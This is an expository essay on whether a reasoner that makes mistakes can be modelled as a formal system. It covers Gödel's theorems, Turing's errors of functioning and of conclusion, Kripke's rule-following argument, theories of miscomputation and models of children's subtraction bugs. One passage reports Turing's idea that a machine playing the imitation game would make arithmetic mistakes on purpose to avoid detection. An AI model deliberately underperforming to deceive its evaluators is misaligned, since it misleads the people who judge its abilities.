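# Consistency, error and self-correction: can a reasoner that makes mistakes be modelled as a formal system?

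## What do formal systems, consistency and soundness mean?

In logic, a formal system is a language together with axioms and rules of inference, specified so exactly that a mechanical procedure can check any proof. Logicians built such systems in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to make mathematical reasoning fully explicit, and found that a handful of axioms and rules covered practically all the methods of proof that mathematicians used. But people assert falsehoods, contradict themselves and take things back. Whether a formal system can describe a reasoner like that is a question for logic and for epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Interest in the question grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, from which the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in 1961 that the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose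 Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* surveys the long history of responses to his argument.

Much of the dispute depends on words that have exact meanings in logic. In everyday speech, a consistent person is more or less a reliable one, but a consistent formal system can still prove false statements.

### A system with one axiom and two rules

The logician Emil Post worked with a very bare notion of formal system, in which axioms are strings of symbols and rules turn strings into other strings. The Oxford lecture notes *Formal systems* illustrate it with a system that has only three symbols, `p`, `q` and `-`, and a single axiom, `-p-q--`. Every theorem has a row of dashes before the `p`, a row between the `p` and the `q`, and a row after the `q`. The rules are:

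1. add one dash to the middle row and one to the last row;
2. add one dash to the first row and one to the last row.

A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. Here is a proof with three lines:

- `-p-q--` (axiom)
- `-p--q---` (by rule 1)
- `--p--q----` (by rule 2)

So `--p--q----` is a theorem, and anyone can check this without knowing what the symbols mean. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, quotes a 1933 lecture in which Gödel likewise said that inference rules concern only the outward structure of formulas, so a machine could apply them.

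On the obvious reading, `p` means "plus" and `q` means "equals", so the last line means 2 + 2 = 4. Every theorem is then true, because the axiom is 1 + 1 = 2 and each rule adds one to both sides. Every true sum of two positive whole numbers is also a theorem, since the rules can build up any pair of rows from the axiom. But this reading is not part of the system, and the proofs stay the same if we choose another. If `q` means "is at least", every theorem is still true, but some true strings, such as `-p-q-` (1 + 1 is at least 1), are not theorems. If `q` means "is less than", every theorem is false, including the axiom.

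### Four properties that come apart

Systems for arithmetic also have signs for "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some", and usually the standard rules of classical logic for using them. A language with "not" can express contradictions, so there are four properties to keep separate.

- A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- It is sound if all its theorems are true. For arithmetic this means true of the ordinary whole numbers.
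- It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation.
- A set of sentences is closed under logical consequence if it contains everything that follows logically from its members.

Soundness depends on whether what a system proves is true of the world, or at least of the numbers, whereas consistency and completeness depend only on which strings have proofs. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. Usage varies, and the Oxford notes treat "consistent" and "sound" as synonyms. That does no harm for sums written in dashes, but it would seriously confuse a discussion of reasoners that make mistakes.

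Closure is easy to overlook because the usual formal systems have it built in. Their rules ensure that they can prove whatever follows from the sentences they prove. A list of sentences doesn't have to be closed. For example, a list containing only "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" lacks "2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6". A person's assertions aren't closed either, because no one asserts every consequence of what they assert.

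Closure matters most when a system contains a contradiction. Suppose a system with the classical rules proves both a sentence A and its negation, and let B be any sentence.

1. A (a theorem, by supposition)
2. not-A (also a theorem, by supposition)
3. A or B (from line 1, since "A or B" holds whenever A does)
4. B (from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out A)

Since B was arbitrary, the system proves every sentence, including "0 = 1". Logicians call this explosion. An inconsistent classical system is therefore complete, but its completeness is useless. Explosion also gives consistency several equivalent definitions in classical logic. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists them together: the system never proves both a sentence and its negation; it does not prove a fixed absurdity, such as "0 is not equal to 0"; there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

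The short proof above works only if the system's rules allow lines 3 and 4. Without rules of inference, a list containing "2 + 2 = 5" and "2 + 2 is not 5" has one contradiction, and nothing else follows from it.

### Programs that print sentences

A formal system can represent a running program, and vice versa, because each produces a set of sentences that a machine can list.

A machine can check proofs in a formal system, so it can also find them all. It goes through every finite string of symbols in order of length, tests whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of each one that is. The lecture notes *Computability theory* describe essentially this procedure. Sieg reports that Gödel, in a 1939 logic course, described a machine with a crank that writes down one logical truth at each turn and reaches every logical truth if somebody keeps turning.

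Listing theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem. Someone who watches the printout for a particular sentence will eventually see it if it is a theorem. If it is not, they may wait forever without knowing whether it will appear next. Gödel also drew this contrast, using the example of a typewriter that rings a bell exactly when the typed formula is a logical truth. One could build such a typewriter for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that none is possible for the full logic of "every" and "some".

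We can also turn a program into a formal system by treating its starting state as an axiom and each of its operations as a rule leading from one state to the next. A record of the run up to the moment the program prints a sentence then counts as a proof of that sentence, and a machine can check the record by repeating the run. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lucas himself relied on this correspondence: with enough time, paper and patience, one could write down an analogue of the machine's operations, and it would be a formal proof. The construction works even if the printed sentences are false or contradict one another, so a program that prints "2 + 2 = 5" gives a formal system with that sentence as a theorem.

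The theorems of that system are the printed sentences and no others. We could instead take the printed sentences as axioms of an ordinary system with classical logic. But a machine must be able to check whether any given sentence is an axiom, and running a program that only lists sentences doesn't settle whether one it has not yet printed will appear later. William Craig solved this problem by changing the axioms. If the program prints A as its nth sentence, the new axiom is "A and A and … and A", with n copies of A. A machine can test a candidate by counting the copies, running the program until it has printed n sentences, and checking whether the nth is A. The new axioms have the same consequences as the old ones. In *Degrees of formal systems*, Shoenfield states Craig's theorem that a theory is axiomatizable if and only if it is recursively enumerable, which means that a machine can list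 its sentences.

So the same printout corresponds to two different systems. If the program prints a contradiction, the system made from its operations still proves only what the program prints, but the system with classical logic proves every sentence.

### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems concern a formal system, call it F, that meets three conditions.

- A mechanical procedure can list F's axioms.
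- F contains enough arithmetic. For the first theorem, Robinson arithmetic is enough, a system of seven axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. The usual proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for the whole numbers, has plenty for both: it adds the principle of induction, by which a property belongs to every number if zero has it and each number passes it on to the next.
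- F is consistent.

The first incompleteness theorem is that F's language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. The second is that F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

The theorems need each of these conditions. An inconsistent classical system proves everything, including its own consistency. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete and consistent system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is also consistent and complete, but no program can list it. Gödel's proof of the first theorem assumed a little more than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser replaced that stronger assumption with consistency. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes a 1963 postscript in which Gödel credits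 Turing's work with making it possible to state the theorems for every formal system with the required arithmetic.

The proof begins by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is then a claim about numbers that a machine can check, and F has enough arithmetic to prove each correct instance. F can therefore express "the sentence with code m has a proof in F" as "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code m".

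The next step is the self-reference, which Gödel first explains informally in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. The formulas with one blank for a number can be listed as R(1), R(2), R(3) and so on. F's language can express the property that a number n has when F does not prove R(n) with n itself in the blank, so some formula on the list, R(q), expresses it. Putting q in the blank of R(q) gives a sentence G, called the Gödel sentence of F. G is true exactly when F does not prove R(q) with q in the blank, and that sentence is G itself. So G is true exactly when F does not prove G, and F can prove this equivalence.

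Suppose F proved G. Some number would code the proof, and F could prove that it does, so F would prove "G has a proof". But F would also prove "G has no proof" from G and the equivalence, so F would be inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true, since G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

The Gödel sentence is "true but unprovable" only if the system is consistent, a condition people often leave out. In an inconsistent classical system, the Gödel sentence is false and provable.

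(Showing that F does not refute G either takes Gödel's extra assumption. Rosser got by without it by using a slightly different sentence.)

The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside F. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G uses only elementary facts about finite strings, and a system like PA can carry it out. So F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G in one more step. Since a consistent F does not prove G, it does not prove Con(F) either.

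Whether F can prove its own consistency depends on how consistency is expressed. Under Rosser's definition of provability, a proof counts only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code number. If F is consistent, this gives exactly the same theorems as the usual definition, yet F can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The second theorem applies to the natural way of writing Con(F). It concerns only proofs in F, so some other system might prove Con(F). A proof in F would be poor evidence of consistency anyway, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes, because an inconsistent system would also contain one.

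### A consistent system that proves a falsehood

The second theorem gives the standard example of a consistent system whose theorems are not all true. The system, PA*, is PA with one added axiom, the negation of Con(PA). This axiom states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. We assume, as nearly every mathematician does, that PA is consistent.

PA*, which is PA together with the negation of Con(PA), is consistent. If it were not, PA could derive a contradiction from the negation of Con(PA), and would therefore prove Con(PA). But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA).

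PA* also proves a false statement, namely its added axiom. The axiom is false because PA has no proof of a contradiction, so no number codes one. PA* proves the axiom in one line, since an axiom counts as its own proof.

Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA*, so a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in PA*. This implication is provable in PA*, so PA*, though consistent, proves the sentence expressing its own inconsistency. Gödel remarked in a parenthesis in his 1931 paper that such systems exist.

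PA* proves a falsehood without contradicting itself. It proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but it also proves that 0 does not code one, that 1 does not, and so on for each number. These theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, yet no finite collection of them yields a contradiction. (Logicians call such a system ω-inconsistent.) The axioms of PA* are true under some interpretations, but those include extra, "infinite" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of these extra numbers codes the supposed proof of a contradiction.

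A reasoner that asserted exactly the theorems of PA* would never contradict itself or make an invalid inference, but it would still be mistaken about its own consistency.

### "There is one" and "there is none"

The false axiom of PA* is an existential claim, that some number has a property a machine can check. Con(PA) is the universal claim that every number lacks that property. If such an existential claim is true, checking the numbers one by one will eventually find an example, which proves the claim. If it is false, the search never ends. For a universal claim, a search can find a counterexample but cannot check every case. A single counterexample would refute "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", but no finite number of confirming cases would prove it.

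Even Robinson arithmetic can check each single case, so it proves every true existential claim about a checkable property and refutes every false universal one. So if a consistent system includes Robinson arithmetic, every universal claim of this kind that it proves is true. If such a claim were false, it would have a counterexample, and the system would also refute the claim and contradict itself. Any false sentence that PA* proves, including the one in the example, must therefore have some other form.

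The claim that a system contains a contradiction is existential, so one finite proof settles it, and a long enough search will find a contradiction if there is one. No finite search can establish that the system is free of contradictions, because that claim is universal and a contradiction could still turn up after a thousand years of searching.

We can also show that something will never appear without searching for it. The Oxford notes *Formal systems* include a well-known puzzle in which the only axiom is `MI` and there are four rules: add a `U` after a final `I`; double everything that follows the `M`; replace `III` with `U`; delete `UU`. Someone could derive strings for a lifetime without finding out whether `MU` is a theorem, but counting the `I`s settles it. The axiom has one `I`. Doubling the string doubles the number of `I`s, replacing `III` takes away three, and the other two rules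 don't change the number, so it can never become a multiple of three. `MU` has no `I`s, and zero is a multiple of three, so `MU` is not a theorem. This argument is about the system and can't be expressed with its four rules, and it convinces only someone who already trusts a little arithmetic. Proofs of consistency for systems such as PA are also arguments about the system, and by Gödel's second theorem they must use something that the system, if it is consistent, cannot prove.

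## Can a machine follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong?

PA* never breaks a rule and still proves a falsehood. Alan Turing made much the same point about machines in 1950. He listed things that critics of machine intelligence said no machine would ever do, including making mistakes.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that people who say machines cannot make mistakes confuse two kinds of error. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to depart from its design. It makes an error of conclusion when it outputs a false proposition.

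Philosophers usually ignore faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical objects and so can't make errors of functioning. Each machine of the kind Turing defined in 1936 has a finite table that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains, completely determines what it does next. If an engineer builds a device to follow the table and a valve blows, the device departs from the table, but the abstract machine is unchanged. Similarly, a sequence of lines that breaks a rule of a formal system such as PA isn't a proof in that system.

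An output can be false only if it means something, so a machine can make errors of conclusion only once somebody gives its signals a meaning. The string `-p-q--` was true on one reading of `q` and false on another, but a machine that prints it goes through the same steps either way.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing gave two examples of machines that can follow their rules perfectly and still produce false statements. One only types "0 = 1" repeatedly. The formal system made from its operations has that false statement as its only theorem, but is consistent because the machine never types the negation. The other draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from what it has observed, and Turing expected any such method to go wrong occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to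 learn French. A machine applying a sensible rule to the same evidence could print the same conclusion.

Anyone who wanted truths about numbers would reject the first machine's rule. The second machine's rule may be the best available. A rule that never went beyond the evidence would avoid the second machine's errors, but would never predict anything.

Turing's paper also contains a wrong sum. He included sample questions and answers to illustrate the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of them, the interrogator requests the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct total is 105721, and forgetting to carry from the tens column to the hundreds gives Turing's figure.

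Turing doesn't comment on the slip or say whether a person or a machine made it. Later in the paper, though, he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. If such a machine produced 105621, it printed a false answer exactly as its program required, and it may well have worked out the true one first. He adds that a mechanical fault in this machine would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

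### Why a machine that always answers must sometimes be wrong

Three years earlier, Turing (1947) had told the London Mathematical Society in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it never to make mistakes.

For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for this job and never allowed to be wrong must sometimes give no answer. Turing was answering the objection that a mathematician would instead look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula. He asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its builders could design it to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people readily overlook these mistakes and give the mathematicians another chance.

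In the 1950 paper Turing described the limitation with a question about machines: will the machine with such-and-such a description ever answer "Yes" to any question? He noted that one can choose the description so that the machine under interrogation answers wrongly or not at all. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that a machine M receives descriptions of programs, and that its job is to answer "Yes" if the program will ever print "Yes", and "No" if it won't. We can write a program D that works like this:

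1. D runs M on D's own description. (D can obtain this description by the kind of self-reference that Gödel used.)
2. If M answers "No", D prints "Yes".
3. If M answers "Yes", D stops without printing anything.

If M answers "No" about D, then D prints "Yes", so M is wrong. If M answers "Yes", then D never prints "Yes", so M is wrong again. The only other possibility is that M never answers, in which case D waits forever and prints nothing. The correct answer is then "No", and M fails to give it.

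Any machine must therefore leave some of these questions unanswered or get some wrong. If it answers them all, it must get infinitely many wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected machine would answer every question correctly, which the argument rules out. These are all errors of conclusion, and a machine that answers every question will make them even if it has no faults.

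The argument doesn't mention intelligence. In the lecture Turing claimed only that several theorems say "almost exactly" what his remark does. To get from the theorems to the remark, we also need the objector's premise that an intelligent reasoner would eventually settle every such question. Turing added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine can show if it makes no pretence at infallibility. He returned to the point in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, where he replied that the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on the machine making no mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require this. (Tolerating mistakes isn't enough for intelligence either. A machine that says "No" to everything always answers.)

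### Adding badly, or computing something else

Turing's definition of an error of functioning refers to the machine's design. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that an engineer who ignored the design could not find malfunctions just by examining the machine.

Take a calculator that always loses the carry from the tens to the hundreds, as in Turing's sum. It seems obvious that it adds badly. But we can define a function, written ⊕, that matches its answers:

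- x ⊕ y = x + y, if the last two digits of x and the last two digits of y add up to less than 100;
- x ⊕ y = x + y − 100, otherwise.

Since 57 and 64 add up to more than 100, 34957 ⊕ 70764 is 105621. The calculator gives the correct value of ⊕ here and for every other pair of numbers it can accept. Its physical dispositions, meaning what it would display after any key presses, are the same whether we say it adds badly or computes ⊕ well.

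In Kripke's example, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic asks what makes it true that by "plus" she meant addition and not "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both. Kripke argued that even a disposition to give the ordinary sum for larger numbers wouldn't settle which she meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions settled it, every systematic mistake would be a correct answer to some other problem.

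Suppose she points to an adding machine and says that she meant whatever function it computes. Kripke thought this doesn't help her. If "the machine" means its program, written on paper, then somebody has to interpret the instructions, and the sceptic can ask what fixes the interpretation. If the program is an abstract object, the sceptic can ask why this physical machine embodies that program and not another.

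If "the machine" means the physical object, it can handle only finitely many numbers before it runs out of space or wears out, so its behaviour fits both addition and infinitely many functions that differ from addition only for larger numbers. It can also break down, as when gears slip or wires melt. We want to say that answers given in that state don't count, but no physical fact makes that state a breakdown. A designer who wanted the machine to compute ⊕ instead of addition might have relied on the gear slipping. Nor can we define a breakdown as a state in which the machine stops adding, because we are trying to find out whether it was adding in the first place.

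Kripke concluded that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended, and isn't a property of the physical object alone.

### Standards from outside the machine

An engineer can usually decide whether a machine is faulty by asking what its designer intended. If the designer meant the calculator to add and it gives a wrong sum, it is faulty. But this doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition, and not some function that differs from it for numbers she never thought about.

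We might instead ask what the calculator is for. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a "goal-contribution" account, on which a thing's function depends on what it contributes to an organism's goals. The account covers both living things and artefacts, allows for malfunctions, and doesn't require knowing the history of natural selection behind a biological function, which is usually unknown. A shopkeeper's calculator contributes to her goals by giving true sums, since with ⊕ she would sometimes charge 100 too little. This singles out addition for any numbers that come up in the shop, but not for numbers that nobody will ever enter. Part of Kripke's problem remains, because addition and its rivals would serve the shopkeeper equally well for those numbers.

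How people use a machine can also set the standard for what it should compute. According to *How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts both use and the designer's intention as sources of a computing function, but only if the system, or at least a properly working system of its kind, can compute that function. Wanting a rock to add therefore doesn't make it a broken calculator.

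People can also find new uses for a machine. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, describe a retired man, Tatsuo Horiuchi, who took up painting with the line and fill tools of the spreadsheet program Excel. Excel's specification, the statement of what the program should do, didn't cover this use, but Excel's developers later promoted his technique and released better drawing tools. The three philosophers conclude that an unforeseen use is not yet an error. On their "pragmatic" definition, a system miscomputes when it permits a use that its specification explicitly forbids. By the same reasoning, the carry-dropping calculator works perfectly well for a teacher who keeps it to show pupils a common slip.

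### Is there such a thing as miscomputation?

Philosophers of computing call these cases "miscomputation". Piccinini was, as far as he knows, the first of them to raise the issue, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*. His example is the bug in the arithmetic unit of Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a costly recall. He argues that any good account of physical computation should make sense of what went wrong. On the simplest account, a physical system computes something whenever we can map its states onto the steps of a computation. This account can't make sense of the bug, because some such mapping exists whatever the system does. The problem resembles Kripke's point about ⊕, and when a reader asked about Kripke, Piccinini agreed that the connection was worth exploring.

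He also distinguishes miscomputing from representing the world falsely. A computer can process false data correctly, and it can still reach a true result after miscomputing. Turing's two kinds of error can also occur separately, since a fault doesn't have to lead to a false output.

Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) treats malfunction as only one type of miscomputation. It divides the making of a computing system into levels, from the specification through the design and the algorithm to the program code, with the hardware underneath. As Buda and colleagues summarise the scheme, "mistakes" are conceptual errors that occur when people at one level misunderstand what people at another want, and "failures" are material errors, such as a badly worded specification or an algorithm that implements it poorly. "Slips" are errors in the code itself, and "operational malfunctions" are hardware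 faults while the program runs. Buda and colleagues present this as a refinement of Turing's distinction and take his errors of conclusion to be failures of design. That reading is narrower than what Turing wrote, because his inductive machine reaches a false conclusion even though nobody has designed it badly.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) argues that computers never compute incorrectly. He attributes a programming mistake to the programmer, because the computer carries out the bad instructions correctly. A hardware fault is a harder case. Suppose the sensitivity of an AND-gate, which gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high, changes so that one high input is enough. It now behaves as an OR-gate. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned, but he holds that a component follows a rule only in the sense that it responds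 according to its physical structure. Because the structure has changed, the rule has changed too, and the output is correct under the new rule.

Tucker agrees with Dewhurst that a device's own structure determines what it computes. He also thinks a device miscomputes only while it is computing, so a calculator with a dead battery doesn't miscompute. He distinguishes a system's actual function, what it computes, from its proper function, what it ought to compute. As Dewhurst reports the view, the proper function depends on facts outside the device, such as its designer's intentions, and a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two functions.

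Suppose a calculator whose designer intended it to add loses a carry and gives 105621 as the answer to Turing's sum. A wire may have broken, the programmer may have left out an instruction, or the designer may have left the carry out of the specification, which the programmer then followed faithfully. The accounts classify these cases as follows.

| Account | Broken wire | Missing instruction | Wrong specification |
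|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Error of functioning, and also of conclusion | Error of conclusion | Error of conclusion |
| Fresco and Primiero | Operational malfunction | Failure, or a slip if the cause is an error in the code itself | Failure, or a mistake if someone misunderstood what the calculator was for |
| Piccinini | Miscomputation, relative to what the manufacturer built | Miscomputation, through bad programming | Miscomputation, relative to the designer's intentions |
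| Tucker | Miscomputation: it computes ⊕ and should add | The same | The same, if the designer's intentions set the standard |
| Dewhurst | Hardware malfunction, but no miscomputation | Programming error, but no miscomputation | Design error, but no miscomputation |

A fourth way to get 105621 is for the user to type 34857 instead of 34957. Piccinini's list of miscomputations, which Dewhurst quotes, includes errors through incorrect use, so this would count as a miscomputation. For Turing, the machine has made no error of either kind, because 105621 is the correct total of the numbers the user entered.

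Much of this disagreement is about words. All the writers in the table could agree on what caused the wrong answer and on whether to fix the hardware or the program. Dewhurst does not object to people using "miscomputation" loosely, and he accepts that Tucker's mismatches explain what they usually mean by it.

Philosophers disagree about what the calculator with the broken wire is computing. Tucker and Dewhurst can both answer that it is computing ⊕. The question is harder for those who, like Piccinini, think that a device computes because it has the function of computing. Fresco and Shagrir (2026) present the difficulty as a dilemma in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*. It arises if a system counts as computing only when it meets a norm. If the norm is to compute one specific function, such as addition, then a system that departs from addition isn't computing at all. If the norm is to compute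 some function or other, then a system that computes ⊕ meets it and has done nothing wrong. Either way, there is no miscomputation. Tucker seems to avoid the dilemma because he doesn't use the norm to decide whether the system computes.

### When nobody wrote the specification

The table assumes that somebody decided what the calculator should do. Modern machine-learning systems learn from examples, which makes them closer to Turing's inductive machine, and Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no proper specification of its function. They add two types of error for these systems. An error of prediction is a wrong answer, and they regard some of these as inevitable because the model only approximates its target and the data contain noise. An error of justification is a right answer for the wrong reason. For example, one classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs, but it relied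 on the background because many of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

Human reasoners have no written specification either. Dewhurst applies his distinction to the brain and suggests that some mental disorders resemble design errors more than hardware faults. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Justin Garson, a child in an abusive home develops aggressive habits that help there but cause trouble elsewhere. The child's brain may be working properly, but in an environment that no longer suits what it learned.

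Lucas likened human mistakes to the malfunctions of a machine, and that comparison needs a standard of correct working for people. The goal-contribution account takes that standard from the person's own goals, so a bookkeeper who drops a carry has failed because she was trying to balance the accounts. But this shows only that her answer is wrong, not that anything in her has malfunctioned. She may have made a slip in the right method or correctly followed a bad one.

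## Can an exact model describe a reasoner that makes mistakes?

If a bookkeeper writes 105621 for a sum that comes to 105721, what she wrote is false, but the report that she wrote it is true. In general, "R asserts S" can be true of a reasoner R when the sentence S is false. A consistent theory can also describe an inconsistent reasoner, one that asserts both S and not-S. "R asserts S" and "R asserts not-S" don't contradict each other, because the negation of "R asserts S" is "R does not assert S".

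### Proving that a program prints "0 = 1"

Peano arithmetic (PA) can serve as the theory. Let M be a program that takes no input, prints "0 = 1" at step 12, and prints "0 is not 1" at step 20. As in Gödel's proof, we can code the record of M's first 12 steps as a number c and the string "0 = 1" as a number k. Then "c codes a correct record of M's first 12 steps, and at step 12 M prints the string with code k" is a claim about numbers that a machine can check. PA proves every true claim of this kind, so it proves that M prints "0 = 1" at step 12 and, likewise, that M prints "0 is not 1" at step 20.

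PA doesn't thereby prove 0 = 1. The string appears in the theorem only as its code number k, so the theorem is about k, not about whether 0 equals 1. To infer S from "M prints S", we would need a further axiom that whatever M prints is true. For this M, adding that axiom to PA would immediately produce a contradiction, but we don't need the axiom to predict what M prints.

For every step and every string, PA proves either that M prints the string at that step or that it doesn't. So PA predicts M exactly, one step at a time. General facts about a program can be harder to prove. For example, suppose another program lists the theorems of PA. PA proves what that program prints at any given step, but if PA is consistent, it can't prove that the program never prints "0 = 1", since that would amount to proving PA's own consistency.

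### Subtraction with a faulty rule

Researchers have built models like this of real people. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, not just identify it. They modelled wrong answers as the correct execution of a faulty procedure, and called the faults "bugs", as in computer programs.

To work out 52 − 17, a pupil who knows the standard method sees that 2 is less than 7, borrows from the 5, and calculates 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, which gives 35. A pupil with the "smaller from larger" bug subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, whichever is on top. This pupil calculates 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, which gives 45. The faulty procedure is just as definite as the standard one. It also gives the right answer whenever no column needs borrowing, so this pupil correctly calculates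 57 − 12 = 45.

A definite procedure can look like carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. One word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828. From right to left, his columns came to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3 and got 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

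Brown and Burton used a program called BUGGY to analyse a subtraction test taken by 1,300 pupils in the fourth to sixth grades. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, reports that about 40% of the pupils used essentially correct procedures and about 40% made systematic errors. The other 20% made errors that looked random to the program. The three most common bugs were these:

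| Bug | Example | Correct answer | Pupils out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from zero: change the 0 to 9 but don't go on to borrow from the next column | 103 − 45 = 158 | 58 | 107 |
| Smaller from larger | 253 − 118 = 145 | 135 | 54 |
| Skip over a zero when borrowing, and treat 0 − N as N | 204 − 25 = 129 | 179 | 34 |

One could invent a faulty procedure to fit almost any wrong answer, but Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if the bug generates the pupil's answers to an entire test. It has to predict the digits of the wrong answers as well as which answers will be wrong. For example, VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who skips over zeros when borrowing. This bug predicts that the pupil will answer 98 to 305 − 117, where the correct answer is 188, but will get 315 − 117 right. Some pupils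 had two bugs at once, and neither bug alone predicted all their wrong answers.

The match is exact only if the pupil makes no slips, such as writing 4 for 7 − 2. VanLehn treats slips, which experts also make, as noise, and he left them out of the data he used to test his theory. So the bug models describe a pupil's procedure but do not predict every digit the pupil writes.

A different model also left some errors unexplained. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea wrote condition-and-action rules for subtraction, then modelled errors by making small changes, such as leaving out a rule or adding one from another kind of arithmetic. They tested the model on more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, and it accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding misremembered number facts. They also offered a simpler interpretation of the errors that Brown and Burton had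 analysed, so the same wrong answers can fit more than one account of how pupils produce them.

### Where the bugs come from

VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, reports that an improved program, Debuggy, found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. He stresses that bugs are only a notation for systematic errors and don't explain them. Bugs also come and go over short periods, often without any teaching in between, and sometimes one replaces another in the middle of a test.

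Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain both the bugs and the changes. They suppose that a pupil follows an incomplete procedure until some step is impossible. A computer program would typically halt there, but the pupil improvises a "repair" and carries on. Suppose a pupil who hasn't learned to borrow from zero tries 305 − 109, which is 196. The pupil needs to borrow for the units column, but the tens digit is 0 and can't go down by one. Skipping that step gives 206, while taking one from the 3 instead gives 106. Both bugs come from the same incomplete procedure.

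In a chapter on the theory, VanLehn describes a third-grader who answered the first four problems of a test correctly and then got two wrong, apparently with two different bugs. Both problems required borrowing from zero. On the first, the child skipped the impossible step, and on the second, they went back to the units column and took the smaller digit from the larger. One incomplete procedure with two repairs accounts for both answers. The theory helps make sense of the change of bug, but it doesn't predict the change because it doesn't specify which repair a pupil will choose.

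Brown and VanLehn also wanted their theory to rule out what they called "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil would follow them. They admitted that the part of the theory that generates incomplete procedures was inadequate in known ways. VanLehn later tried to explain those procedures by how children learn, arguing that pupils mostly generalise from worked examples rather than simply following what the teacher tells them. A pupil may overgeneralise, for instance, and borrow even when the two digits in a column are equal. He claimed that, over the whole curriculum, this account predicts the bugs better than learning from explanations does, but he thought it a mediocre model of what happens in a lesson from second to second.

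### Three senses of "modelled by a formal system"

When somebody claims that a formal system models a reasoner, they may mean any of the following:

- (a) The system's theorems are exactly the sentences that the reasoner asserts.
- (b) A program reproduces the process that leads the reasoner to assert them.
- (c) The axioms capture what the idealised reasoner would accept, meaning the reasoner without slips, fatigue or limits of time and memory.

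A mistake affects these models in different ways. Suppose a pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug writes "52 − 17 = 45".

In sense (a), "52 − 17 = 45" has to be a theorem, so the system is unsound. A sound system would be an inaccurate model of this pupil. If the pupil also asserts that 52 − 17 is not 45, perhaps after counting on her fingers, that statement has to be a theorem too, and the system is inconsistent.

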